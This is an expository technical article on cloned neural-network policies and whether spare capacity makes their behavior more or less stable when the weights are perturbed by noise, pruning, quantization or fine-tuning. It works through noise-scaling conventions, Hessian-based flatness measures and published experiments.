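# Spare model capacity and the stability of cloned behavior when weights change

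## Cloned policies, spare capacity and changes to the weights

Behavior cloning trains a policy, a program that chooses an action in each situation, to imitate recorded demonstrations. A human or machine expert performs a task while a recorder stores each state (the sensor readings) and the action the expert took. Supervised learning then adjusts a neural network until it gives similar actions in those states. The resulting network is a cloned policy. Its behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A network can have anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of them.

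A network's weights often change after training. Engineers round them to save memory, delete some to save computation, and train them further on new tasks. Researchers add random noise to them to see what breaks. Designers tend to give a network many more weights than it needs to copy the behavior, and it is unsettled whether the excess makes the copied behavior more or less stable under such changes. There are reasonable arguments for both, and few experiments have varied the excess while holding everything else fixed.

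### Learning to copy

An early example from self-driving research is Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), which described a three-layer network that steered a modified Chevrolet van using a camera picture and a laser range image. The network was trained on 1,200 simulated road scenes, each labeled with the correct steering. In Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), the training examples came from a human driver instead of a simulator. The network learned to match the driver's current steering direction from the live camera image, and it learned a road in about five minutes.

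Training of this kind lowers a loss, a single number for how badly the copy fits. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, use the standard form, an average distance over the recorded states:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ d(π(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N recorded states, uᵢ is the expert's action in that state, π(xᵢ; θ) is the action of the policy with weights θ, and d is a distance between actions, such as the squared difference between two steering angles. If the set of actions is finite, the usual loss is instead the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action.

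That second loss is also used to train language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the expert is whoever wrote the text. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) write that next-token prediction "can be viewed as behavior cloning". (The paper quantizes, or rounds, the actions and not the weights.) The similarity matters because most of the large experiments on disturbed weights use language models. But it is only partial, because a robot's steering error changes the next picture its camera takes, whereas most language tests score one answer to a fixed question.

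### How much capacity is spare

A network has spare capacity when a network with fewer parameters could reach the same behavior through the same training. If p is the network's parameter count and m is the smallest count that would be enough, the spare capacity is p − m. Finding m is harder than counting p because m depends on the training procedure, the family of networks, and how closely the behavior has to match.

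In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) call a model's parameter count "only a coarse indicator" of how complex a learning problem is, since one architecture can learn both simple and complicated functions without changing size.

A more direct approach is to train smaller and smaller networks until one fails. Pomerleau's first network had 29 hidden units and roughly 36,600 connection weights. The 1990 version still drove accurately with 5 hidden units and about 4,950 weights, so most of the original weights seem to have been spare. But Pomerleau also removed one of the two sensors, shrank the output layer and changed the training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

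Small networks can also fail because they are hard to train, even when they could represent the solution. Frankle and Carbin (2018) observed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning can remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing accuracy, but the remaining sparse networks are generally hard to train from the start. The smallest network that can be trained is therefore often larger than the smallest one that works. *PoPS* (2020) combines the searches for these two sizes in policy networks. It prunes a trained policy, counts the surviving weights in each layer, builds a dense network of about that size, trains it on the original policy's experience, and repeats the process.

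How far a policy can be pruned depends on which weights are kept. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) trained policies, removed the smallest 20% of the weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and repeated the cycle. Policies cloned from an expert could be pruned further before performance fell than policies that learned the same tasks by trial and error. When the remaining weights were in randomly chosen positions, performance fell at much lower sparsity. Because the networks were retrained after every cut, these results show how few weights are enough to learn the task, and a finished policy might tolerate far less pruning.

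In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) started with a full-sized network at random weights, picked d random directions in the space of all weights, and let training move the weights only along those. The smallest d that reaches 90% of normal performance is the problem's intrinsic dimension. It was about 750 for a handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 parameters. For policies that learned by searching for reward rather than by cloning, it was 4 out of 562 for balancing a pendulum, 700 out of 166,673 for a simulated walking humanoid, and 6,000 out of 1,005,974 for the video game Pong.

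Those figures depend heavily on the 90% threshold. Matching a very well-tuned network exactly could take nearly as many dimensions as the network had parameters. Li and colleagues also searched for small networks directly by training 1,000 small ordinary ones on the digits, and the smallest that succeeded mostly needed more parameters than the random-direction method had used.

Capacity can also be measured by how much data a model can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on random data until they could hold no more, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for the GPT family. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) made the same kind of measurement on a different family of small Transformers (the network design behind most language models) and found about 0.78 bits. So no universal constant converts parameters into capacity, and the amount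 of training data per parameter, which many studies use as a stand-in, has the same limitation.

### Four ways to change the weights

All the disturbances that matter here turn trained weights θ into θ + Δ. They differ in what Δ looks like.

| Perturbation | Change to one weight θᵢ | Pattern across the network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random draw | small, everywhere, in no preferred direction |
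| Pruning | −θᵢ if removed, otherwise 0 | the full size of the weight in some places, nothing elsewhere |
| Quantization | rounded value minus θᵢ | usually at most half a rounding step, nearly everywhere |
| Fine-tuning | the sum of the new training steps | directed by the new data |

A comparison between small and large networks can reverse depending on whether the experimenter adds noise of the same size to every weight or scales the noise with each weight's size. Pruning usually removes the smallest weights first, so removing half the weights changes θ by much less than half its length. Removing a whole layer concentrates the change in one place. Quantization error is a fixed function of the weights, though it looks like noise, and some methods use sample inputs to choose the rounding that changes the outputs least.

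Fine-tuning differs from other weight changes because the new data determine the direction of the change. Pomerleau encountered this problem in 1990, when a long straight stretch of road near the end of training would make his driving network "forget" how to handle curves and learn to steer straight ahead. He addressed it by keeping a varied buffer of older images in the training set.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 copies of 19 language models altered by methods including noise, pruning, several forms of quantization and layer removal. When the output probabilities of two copies of a model had shifted equally far on the same text, nearly the same number of token choices had changed in each, whatever the method. The nine families of perturbation agreed to within about 5.5%. They did not include fine-tuning, so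 the result cannot be carried over to it.

Equal distance in the outputs is a stricter condition than an equal dose of damage to the weights. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), two random draws of the same damage at the same dose typically produced accuracies 11.7 percentage points apart. Comparing one noisy copy of a small network with one noisy copy of a large one therefore gives very little evidence about the effect of size.

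### Measuring the drift

Behavior drift is the difference in behavior between the original policy and the perturbed one. The easiest measure to compute is the rise in loss, L(θ + Δ) − L(θ), but it compares each policy with the expert rather than with the other policy.

The missing comparison is action disagreement. The experimenter gives both policies the same states and records how far apart their actions are or, for a finite list of actions, how often their first choices differ. When the policies output probabilities, total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities) is a similar measure. Across Almeida Felicio's copies, the share of changed first choices was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

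Reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another distance between probability distributions. It is easy to misread because, for small disturbances, it grows with the square of the shift in the outputs, while the number of changed choices grows in proportion to the shift. Halving the divergence therefore removes only about 30% of the changed choices.

A cloned policy can drift without any change in its accuracy. For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot chooses left, straight or right in 100 recorded states. Its original policy matches the expert's choice in 80 of them. An engineer then rounds the policy's weights.

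| | Matches expert after rounding | Differs from expert after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Matched before (80) | 74 | 6 |
| Differed before (20) | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the weights change, even though 12 states have switched between right and wrong. If the robot also swapped one wrong turn for another in 2 of the 14 states it got wrong both times, the two policies disagree in 14 states out of 100. Gains can offset losses only if the original clone makes some errors. If it had matched the expert in all 100 states, every change would have lowered its accuracy.

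In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changes between right and wrong "flips" and found the pattern in compressed language models. On seven standard tests, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed copy. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the copy got a different set of questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

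Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance, even though a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, which tends to be smaller for wrong answers. When they rounded the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 4 bits with a method called GPTQ, 3.7% of its right answers on a broad knowledge test changed, compared with 9.5% of its wrong ones.

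Restarting a model, changing the software that runs it or grouping its inputs differently can alter its decisions even when the weights stay the same. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this baseline disagreement separately so that it isn't attributed to compression.

The most important measure of a policy is its success or total reward in a rollout, which is one run in the environment. This score can diverge from all the other measures. When Block and colleagues made tiny changes to the weights of a cloned walking controller, the cloning loss barely changed, but the reward over 1,000-step rollouts swung wildly because each action changes the states that follow.

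### Backup, or more places for error

The argument that spare capacity protects behavior when weights change rests on redundancy. Li and colleagues give a toy problem with 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. From any solution, the numbers can move in 990 independent directions without changing any of the sums, so a random change is mostly harmless. Real networks show similar redundancy. Across 20 digit classifiers whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension (10 in the toy problem) varied by a factor of only 1.33, which means that nearly every added parameter added a harmless direction.

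Language models provide some evidence that spare capacity helps keep behavior stable when weights change. In Dutta and colleagues' test of 4-bit GPTQ, the share of right answers that changed fell from 9.3% to 6.1% to 3.7% as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The method and questions were the same for all three models, but the largest also had wider margins on its right answers, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of a better fit. Larger models were also not always more stable. Under an 8-bit method that also rounds the signals passing between layers, the 34-billion-parameter Yi model changed 36.4% of its right answers, compared with 28.7% for the 6-billion-parameter model.

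The argument against spare capacity is that each extra weight is another one that noise can disturb. A count of harmless directions does not measure how far the weights can safely move, and Li and colleagues caution that they estimated the dimension of the set of solutions, not its volume. The freedom to change some weights may also depend on the values of others. Araya and colleagues analyze a layer of neurons that has to copy a single neuron. With 500 neurons and 100 inputs to each, the layer has 50,500 parameters and an intrinsic dimension of at most 600. One solution is to let one neuron do the copying and set the output weights of the other 499 to zero, which leaves all their input weights free. But noise also changes the output weights, and once those are no longer zero, the idle neurons start to affect the result.

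Further training raises a different worry, because demonstrations constrain a policy only in the states they contain. A large network has more ways than a small one to keep reproducing the demonstrated actions while changing what it does in other states, which a rollout can easily reach. The same freedom might equally let the network learn a new task by changing its weights in directions the old task didn't use.

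In Li and colleagues' toy problem, spare capacity can make the sums more or less sensitive to errors, depending on how the errors scale. Enlarging each group from 100 numbers to 1,000 raises the number of harmless directions from 990 to 9,990, while the number of requirements stays at ten. If every number receives an independent error of the same size as before, the typical error in each sum grows by a factor of √10, about 3.2. If the numbers in a group share its total evenly and each independent error is proportional to the number it disturbs, the typical error in the sum shrinks by the same factor.

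## When extra weights average noise out and when they add it up

In Li and colleagues' toy problem, extra weights had opposite effects under two kinds of noise, and an example with a single weight shows why. Suppose part of a policy multiplies an input x by a weight w. A larger network can instead multiply each of k copies of x by w/k and add the results, which still gives w·x.

Now noise adds an independent random error to each of the k weights. Some errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with √k instead of k. If the error on each weight has standard deviation s (its typical size), the output error has standard deviation s·x·√k. Whether the output error grows or shrinks as weights are added therefore depends on how s changes with k.

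Absolute noise gives every weight an error with the same standard deviation σ. The output error is σx√k, so it grows with the number of copies k. Relative noise gives each weight an error proportional to its size, r·w/k. The output error is then r·w·x/√k, so more copies reduce it. An experimenter can also fix the total length of the noise, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors across all the weights. A total length ℓ gives each weight an error of about ℓ/√k, and the output error is ℓx for any k.

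With w = x = 1 and noise of 0.01, the typical output errors are:

| Noise | One weight of 1 | 100 copies, each weight 0.01 | 100 different features, each weight about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relative | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Fixed total length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The three conventions give the same error for a single weight. For 100 copies, the largest error is 100 times the smallest, even though three experimenters, each using a different convention, could all truthfully report noise of 0.01.

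### Copies and different features

Relative noise averages out only because the copies duplicate one another. They all push the output in the same direction, so their contributions add up in proportion to k while their errors add up in proportion to √k. A network might instead use its k weights to read k different features, such as the curve of a road and the distance to the curb. If the features vary independently, their contributions sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel, so the sum grows only in proportion to √k. Each weight then has to be around 1/√k to keep the output at its usual size, and a relative error of r on each weight produces an output error of about r, the same as for a single weight.

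Some arrangements of extra weights are more sensitive to noise than a single weight. If two weights of 10 and −9 read the same input of 1, the output is 1, but independent noise of 1% on each weight gives a typical error of 0.13. The cloning loss does not rule out such a solution, though weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages it.

Spare capacity can therefore protect a network from relative noise. The network may hold several copies of the same feature, which average the noise out, or weights at zero, which the noise leaves at zero. A network of the same size that needs all its weights for different features lacks this protection.

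Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this comparison in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to separate either handwritten 0s from 7s (the easy task) or 7s from 9s (the hard task), then added a random number between −a and a to every weight. Across 100 random starts, the easy-task networks kept their accuracy under substantially more noise. They also lost accuracy more slowly when the experimenters pruned the smallest weights.

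Both tasks used the same network size and training procedure. But an easy pair of images probably leaves wider margins as well as more unused capacity, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The scale of the weights doesn't explain the result. The easy-task networks were more robust on both the digits and a set of clothing images, although their weights had a smaller spread than the hard-task weights on the digits and a larger spread on the clothing.

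### Noise before and after a neuron

Real networks duplicate neurons, and absolute noise averages out across the copies' incoming weights but adds up across their outgoing weights. Suppose 100 copies of a neuron each have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.01. Absolute noise of 0.01 on the incoming weights disturbs each neuron's activity by 0.01. The outgoing weights multiply those disturbances by 0.01 before they are summed, which leaves an output error of 0.001. The same noise on the outgoing weights gives an output error of 0.1.

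Takiyama and Okada (2012), in *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy*, studied a model in which extra neurons average noise out. The model's output is a weighted average over N neurons, each with a readout weight of order 1/N. Adding neurons while keeping two outputs made learning more stable against noise in the neurons' activity and in the learning process.

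How much copies increase the error under absolute noise also depends on how training divides the scale between incoming and outgoing weights. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Dividing such a neuron's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. In the example, this puts all the weights of the 100 copies at 0.1. The incoming and outgoing weights then each contribute an error of 0.01, for a total of about 0.014, the same as for one neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1.

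### Wider layers

A full layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, but each output depends on only n of them. If the noise has a fixed total length d, each weight changes by about d/n. With inputs around 1 in size, the error in one output is (d/n)·√n = d/√n, so making the layer 16 times wider cuts the error to a quarter. Absolute noise, with a fixed size σ on each weight, gives an error of σ√n, which quadruples with the same widening. Relative noise, which changes each weight by a fraction r of its size, gives an error of about r at every width, provided the weights are around 1/√n, a common scale for wide layers.

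In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Ito, Yamada and colleagues use the fixed-length case to explain why wide networks look flat, meaning that their loss hardly rises when the weights move in a random direction. They trained image classifiers at up to 32 times the standard width, then moved each one's weights in a random direction by the distance between two independently trained classifiers of that width. A modest increase in width was enough to make the drop in accuracy negligible. Weight decay kept the distance from growing much with width, so in wider networks a push of roughly the same length was spread over more weights. The activity of the hidden neurons also stayed closer to the original in wider networks, as expected from the arithmetic.

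This advantage depends on how the push is measured. In a layer whose weights are around 1/√n, all the weights together have length √n, so a push of fixed length becomes a smaller fraction of the weights as n grows. If the push were instead a constant fraction of that length, the error would be r at every width. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) uses a layer-relative measure, setting the noise in each layer as a multiple of the spread of that layer's initial weights. Because initial weights are usually smaller in wider layers, each weight in a wider layer gets less noise.

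Random weight changes also poorly predict the effects of directed ones. When Ito and colleagues compared two independently trained networks the same distance apart, the hidden activity followed a qualitatively different pattern from the one random noise produced.

When extra capacity comes from more layers instead of wider ones, errors in early layers pass through all the later ones. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) compares three image classifiers and finds that deeper ones are likely to amplify errors, though the three designs differ in more than depth.

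### The best size for a network with noisy synapses

In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, Raman and O'Leary (2018) varied spare capacity while holding the task fixed. They built a small "teacher" network with random, fixed weights and recorded its outputs for 1,000 inputs. "Student" networks then learned to reproduce those outputs, much as a cloned policy learns an expert's actions, except that no environment responded to what the students did. Raman and O'Leary made every student large enough to match the teacher perfectly, and set the larger students' starting weights so that their outputs, and therefore their errors, were identical to those of the smallest student.

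In each learning cycle, three things moved the N weights of a student:

- a step that reduced the error, with a fixed length;
- a disturbance unrelated to the task, also with a fixed length, which stood for mistakes in the learning rule and for changes caused by other learning;
- independent noise on each weight, which stood for unreliable synapses (the connections between neurons) and whose total length grew with √N.

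Without the independent noise, larger students learned faster and ended with a lower error. With a small amount of it, adding redundant neurons lowered the final error until the student reached its best size, then raised it. The main test used networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and between 5 and 120 hidden neurons, or roughly 115 to 2,500 weights, with 12 repeats at each of three levels of synaptic noise. Raman and O'Leary also derived a formula for the best size, which falls quickly as synaptic noise rises. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the simulations are the stronger evidence. Raman and Rotondo published a version with O'Leary in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019, with the same conclusion.

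A rule in Raman and O’Leary's *Frozen algorithms* (2021), a review of how brain wiring affects learning, helps explain the two effects. On average, a small random weight change of length ℓ raises the loss by

½ · ℓ² · C/N

where C is the loss's curvature, or how sharply it bends, added up over all N weights. If ℓ is fixed, extra weights that add little curvature dilute the damage. If every weight gets its own noise of standard deviation σ, then ℓ² is Nσ², and the rise is ½σ²C. The number of weights has dropped out. By this rule, independent noise does more harm in a larger network only if the extra weights add curvature, which they do when the output depends on them. The 100 copies in the first example add a great deal.

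These results apply only partly to a finished policy. The students kept learning while noise was being added, so their final error depended on both how much error the noise caused and how much learning corrected. A finished policy running on a noisy chip no longer learns, so it can't correct these errors. The benefit of size also depends on the learning rule. *Frozen algorithms* considers a rule that changes all the weights at random and keeps the change if performance improves. In a larger network, such a change aligns less with the most useful direction, which counteracts the gain from redundancy.

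Small circuits can perform as well as large ones and still be more fragile. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, modeled the ring of neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. They showed that four neurons can hold any direction steadily if the strength of excitation between neighbors is exactly right. Theorists had assumed this takes a large network, since a small one should drift toward a few preferred directions. If the strength is slightly wrong, the stored direction drifts. The error a ring can tolerate grows in proportion to its number of neurons, so a 20-neuron ring can tolerate about three times as much as a 6-neuron ring. Resistance to random noise in the neurons' activity also grew in proportion to size.

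In the mistuning result, the larger ring does better because its neurons divide the circle more finely, not because errors average out. When mistuned, it drifts more slowly, and the directions it drifts toward lie closer together. Noorman and colleagues changed one number that sets the strength of every connection, so all the weights were wrong together. Averaging doesn't reduce that kind of error. If all 100 copies in the first example are 1% too large, the output is 1% too large, just as with one weight.

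### Which kind of noise occurs in practice

Analog chips store weights as the electrical conductances of memory cells and multiply in those cells, which saves energy but makes the weights imprecise. The cells have a limited range, so the chip has to scale each group of weights to fit it. For this reason, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, scale the noise to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that produces one of a layer's output channels. The noise therefore has the same typical size for every weight in a filter, however small the weight, and is larger in filters with a larger maximum weight.

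When noise scales with the largest weight in a filter, one large weight can greatly increase the error from redundant copies. If a filter contains only 100 copies with weights of 0.01, noise at 1% of the largest weight is 0.0001 per weight, and the output error is 0.001. Adding one unrelated weight of 1 raises the noise to 0.01 per weight and the output error to about 0.1. Rounding weights to evenly spaced values has a similar effect, because the largest weight in a group usually sets the spacing.

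Faults in digital memory can flip individual bits. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, worked out the expected damage when every bit has the same small probability p of flipping. For weights stored as B-bit integers, the variance of a neuron's output error is

p(1 − p) · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · Σxᵢ²

This term does not depend on the weights, so the noise is absolute, and every additional active input adds to the total. A second term does depend on the weights, but it is proportional to p² and usually small. Consistent with this, Bacellar and colleagues find that sparser networks, in which each neuron reads fewer inputs, withstand bit flips better. A wider network also stores more bits, so it has more flips at a fixed flip rate.

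Floating-point weights, which are stored as a fraction and an exponent, fit none of the three conventions. Most bit flips in the fraction change a weight by a small percentage, but a flip in the highest exponent bit can multiply a small 32-bit weight by 2¹²⁸. No realistic number of copies would average out that change.

Optimizer noise, the randomness that comes from computing each training step on a small sample of the data, is harder to classify. Its errors are not independent across weights, and a weight with no effect on the loss receives no error. Many training programs cap the total length of the gradient, which brings plain gradient descent closer to the fixed-length convention. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the steps so that most weights move by similar amounts, which is closer to absolute noise. A wider network trained with Adam at the same learning rate can therefore move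 farther in total at each step.

When errors all push the output in the same direction, their total effect grows in proportion to k rather than √k. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues calculated the worst case for a classifier's margin in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021). If every weight in the last layer can shift by up to ε, the gap between two classes' scores can change by as much as 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs. With 100 inputs of 1 and ε = 0.01, the gap can change by 2, whereas independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 would typically change it by about 0.14. A larger network has more weights that an attacker or a systematic fault can shift so that their effects add up.

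### Training with injected noise

Training can make a network more tolerant of noise without changing its size. The usual method adds fresh random noise to the weights or computations at every training step, so training favors weights that still work when disturbed. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes such training as a fundamental tool for noisy analog chips.

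A network can reduce the effect of absolute noise by making its weights larger. *Walking Noise* (2022) reports that networks trained with noise in their layers' computations were more robust when their weights were free to grow than when they were capped. The growth occurred mainly in networks with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size and so lets the weights grow without changing the result. Two networks of different sizes could therefore differ in their tolerance of absolute noise simply because training left their weights at different scales.

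The filter-scaled noise that Jacobson and colleagues used closes this way out, since enlarging a filter enlarges its noise as well. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to sort pictures into 100 classes, and averaged the results over three training runs and ten draws of noise:

| Noise in training | Accuracy with no test noise | Test noise 0.03 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
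|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Changing only the training raised the same network's accuracy by 14 percentage points at the highest test noise, but lowered it by about 2 points when there was no noise. Raising the training noise gradually improved accuracy at the highest noise further, to 65.3%. In a simulation of an analog chip with large errors, this gradual method raised accuracy from 65.6% to 74.3%.

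*On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* reports that matching the noise in training to the noise the network will meet in use improves robustness significantly. Engineers had generally assumed that the two should match, but Jacobson and colleagues found that training with somewhat more noise than the test was slightly better. The gain in accuracy over matched noise was negligible at a test noise of 0.02 and about 2 points at 0.07, where accuracy varied by nearly 3 points between draws of noise. Training without noise was about as good as matched noise at 0.02 but about 12 points worse at 0.07.

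Training length also matters. In a run without injected noise, accuracy with clean weights kept rising until the end, but accuracy with noisy weights peaked earlier and then declined. If a small and a large network reach that peak at different times, comparing them after the same number of training steps can show a difference in robustness that comes from timing rather than size.

How a model produces its output can also affect how much weight noise it tolerates. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) compares language models that write one token at a time with diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several rounds. On a partly analog cluster of 16 chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise. The paper attributes this to the fact that they finalize each token later, when more of the surrounding text is in place.

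## Flat minima and the width of the network

The examples with copied weights are easy to calculate because the output is a simple sum. In a trained network, many weights interact, so researchers study the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Training usually ends near a minimum, a point from which no small move lowers the loss. The minimum is flat if the loss hardly rises when the weights move a given distance, and sharp if it rises steeply. The minima of wide networks often look flatter than those of narrow ones, but the comparison depends on how distance is measured and on what training does with the extra width.

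### Curvature and expected damage

The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives, with one row and one column for each weight. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss bends when weight i moves alone. The entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much moving weight j changes the slope for weight i. For a small change Δ to the weights,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope for weight i. At a minimum, every slope is zero. Now suppose each weight receives an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The product ΔᵢΔⱼ then averages zero for two different weights and σ² for a weight with itself, so only the diagonal entries remain:

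expected rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) · (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_NN)

The diagonal entries of the Hessian sum to its trace, which is the total curvature C in the rule from *Frozen algorithms*. If training stopped short of a minimum, the slopes still average out across draws of noise, but a single draw can raise or lower the loss considerably.

The trace also equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) explains that the trace gives the expected effect of small random noise, while the largest eigenvalue gives the worst case. A move of length ℓ in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by ½ℓ² times the largest eigenvalue.

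If a cloned policy matches the expert exactly in every recorded state and the loss is the squared error, the formula predicts behavior drift directly, because the loss after a perturbation is the average squared difference between the old and new actions. If the policy already makes errors before the perturbation, the rise in loss can understate the drift, as accuracy did for the warehouse robot. In both cases, the formula covers only the recorded states.

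### Steep and flat directions

Suppose a network has ten weights and its loss has a curvature of 100 in each of ten perpendicular directions. The trace is 1,000, and absolute noise of 0.01 per weight raises the loss by 0.05 on average. A larger network might have the same ten steep directions and 999,990 flat ones. Its trace is still 1,000, so the expected rise is still 0.05. The total length of the noise has grown from about 0.03 to 10, but nearly all of it is in directions that don't affect the loss.

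Under absolute noise, then, flat directions don't affect the stability of the behavior. If the total length of the noise were fixed at 0.03 instead, the expected rise would be 100,000 times smaller in the larger network than in the small one.

Nearly flat directions can still do damage if there are enough of them. A curvature of 0.001 in each of the 999,990 extra directions would double the trace. Some of that curvature may come from weight decay and be unrelated to behavior. If the researcher includes the weight decay penalty in the loss, a coefficient of 0.003 can add 0.003 to every diagonal entry, or 3,000 in total for a million weights. *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (2024) reports that such a penalty dominated the trace of an image classifier. A trace that grows with the number of parameters may therefore reflect the penalty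 rather than the policy's sensitivity.

Extra weights can also make an existing steep direction steeper. In the earlier example, 100 weights of 0.01 replaced one weight of 1. If the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, every entry of the Hessian is 1. Moving all 100 weights equally changes the output, and the 99 directions perpendicular to that one are perfectly flat. The curvature in the steep direction is 100, compared with 1 for the single weight. The larger network therefore has 99 more flat directions, but the same absolute noise in each weight raises its expected loss 100 times as much.

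### Rescaling changes the flatness but not the behavior

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection to measuring flatness. The argument uses the rescaling from the earlier example of noise before and after a neuron. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged but changes the Hessian.

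A network with one such neuron shows the effect. The input and the correct output are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Hessian trace | Expected loss rise, absolute noise of 0.01 | Expected loss rise, relative noise of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make both the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. One is the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, but that volume is infinite for every minimum of these networks, so all of them are equally flat. Another is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can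 shrink the first layer until that distance is enough to set all its weights to zero, which makes the network's output constant.

The rescaling argument challenges the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data. A rescaled network does exactly as well on new data as the original, so the change in sharpness can't matter there. But it does matter when the weights are perturbed. The rescaled network in the table suffers 50 times as much from absolute noise. Two policies can therefore behave identically but differ greatly in how well they withstand the same disturbance to their weights.

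*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that scaling whole layers leaves the ratios of curvatures within one layer unchanged. A minimum that is much steeper for some weights than for others in the same layer will therefore stay uneven after this scaling.

The usual reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure each layer's perturbation relative to the length of that layer's weights. If the noise in layer k has length r‖θₖ‖, where ‖θₖ‖ is the length of the layer's nₖ weights, the expected rise in loss is

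(r²/2) · Σₖ ‖θₖ‖² · tr(Hₖ)/nₖ

where tr(Hₖ) is the part of the trace that belongs to layer k. Multiplying a layer by α multiplies ‖θₖ‖² by α² and divides tr(Hₖ) by α², so the two effects cancel.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls scale-invariant measures promising in experiments but notes that they are invariant only when whole layers are rescaled. Neurons can also be rescaled one at a time. Suppose two neurons each have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten makes the layer-relative sharpness about 25 times as large without changing the output. Measuring sharpness with noise proportional to each weight avoids this problem. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) derives the expected rise in loss under such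 noise as (σ²/2) · Σᵢ θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

Choosing a measure does not determine which disturbance a policy will meet. If a chip adds the same error to every weight, the rescaled network in the table is more fragile, and a relative measure hides the difference. The reply also leaves open how to compare different widths. Dividing by the layer's length removes the advantage that wide layers have under a push of fixed length, and whether that advantage should count is a matter of convention.

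### Measurements at different widths

*Collective variables of neural networks* (2024) tracked the trace of the neural tangent kernel in networks of different sizes. This trace is the sum of the squared derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to all its weights, and it is closely related to the Hessian's trace. Under small absolute noise, the expected squared change in the outputs is proportional to it. Before training, the trace was larger in wider and deeper networks, and training increased it further. This agrees with the earlier calculation for wide layers, in which the error from absolute noise grew with width. It doesn't show that wider networks are more sensitive to relative noise, since their individual weights are usually smaller.

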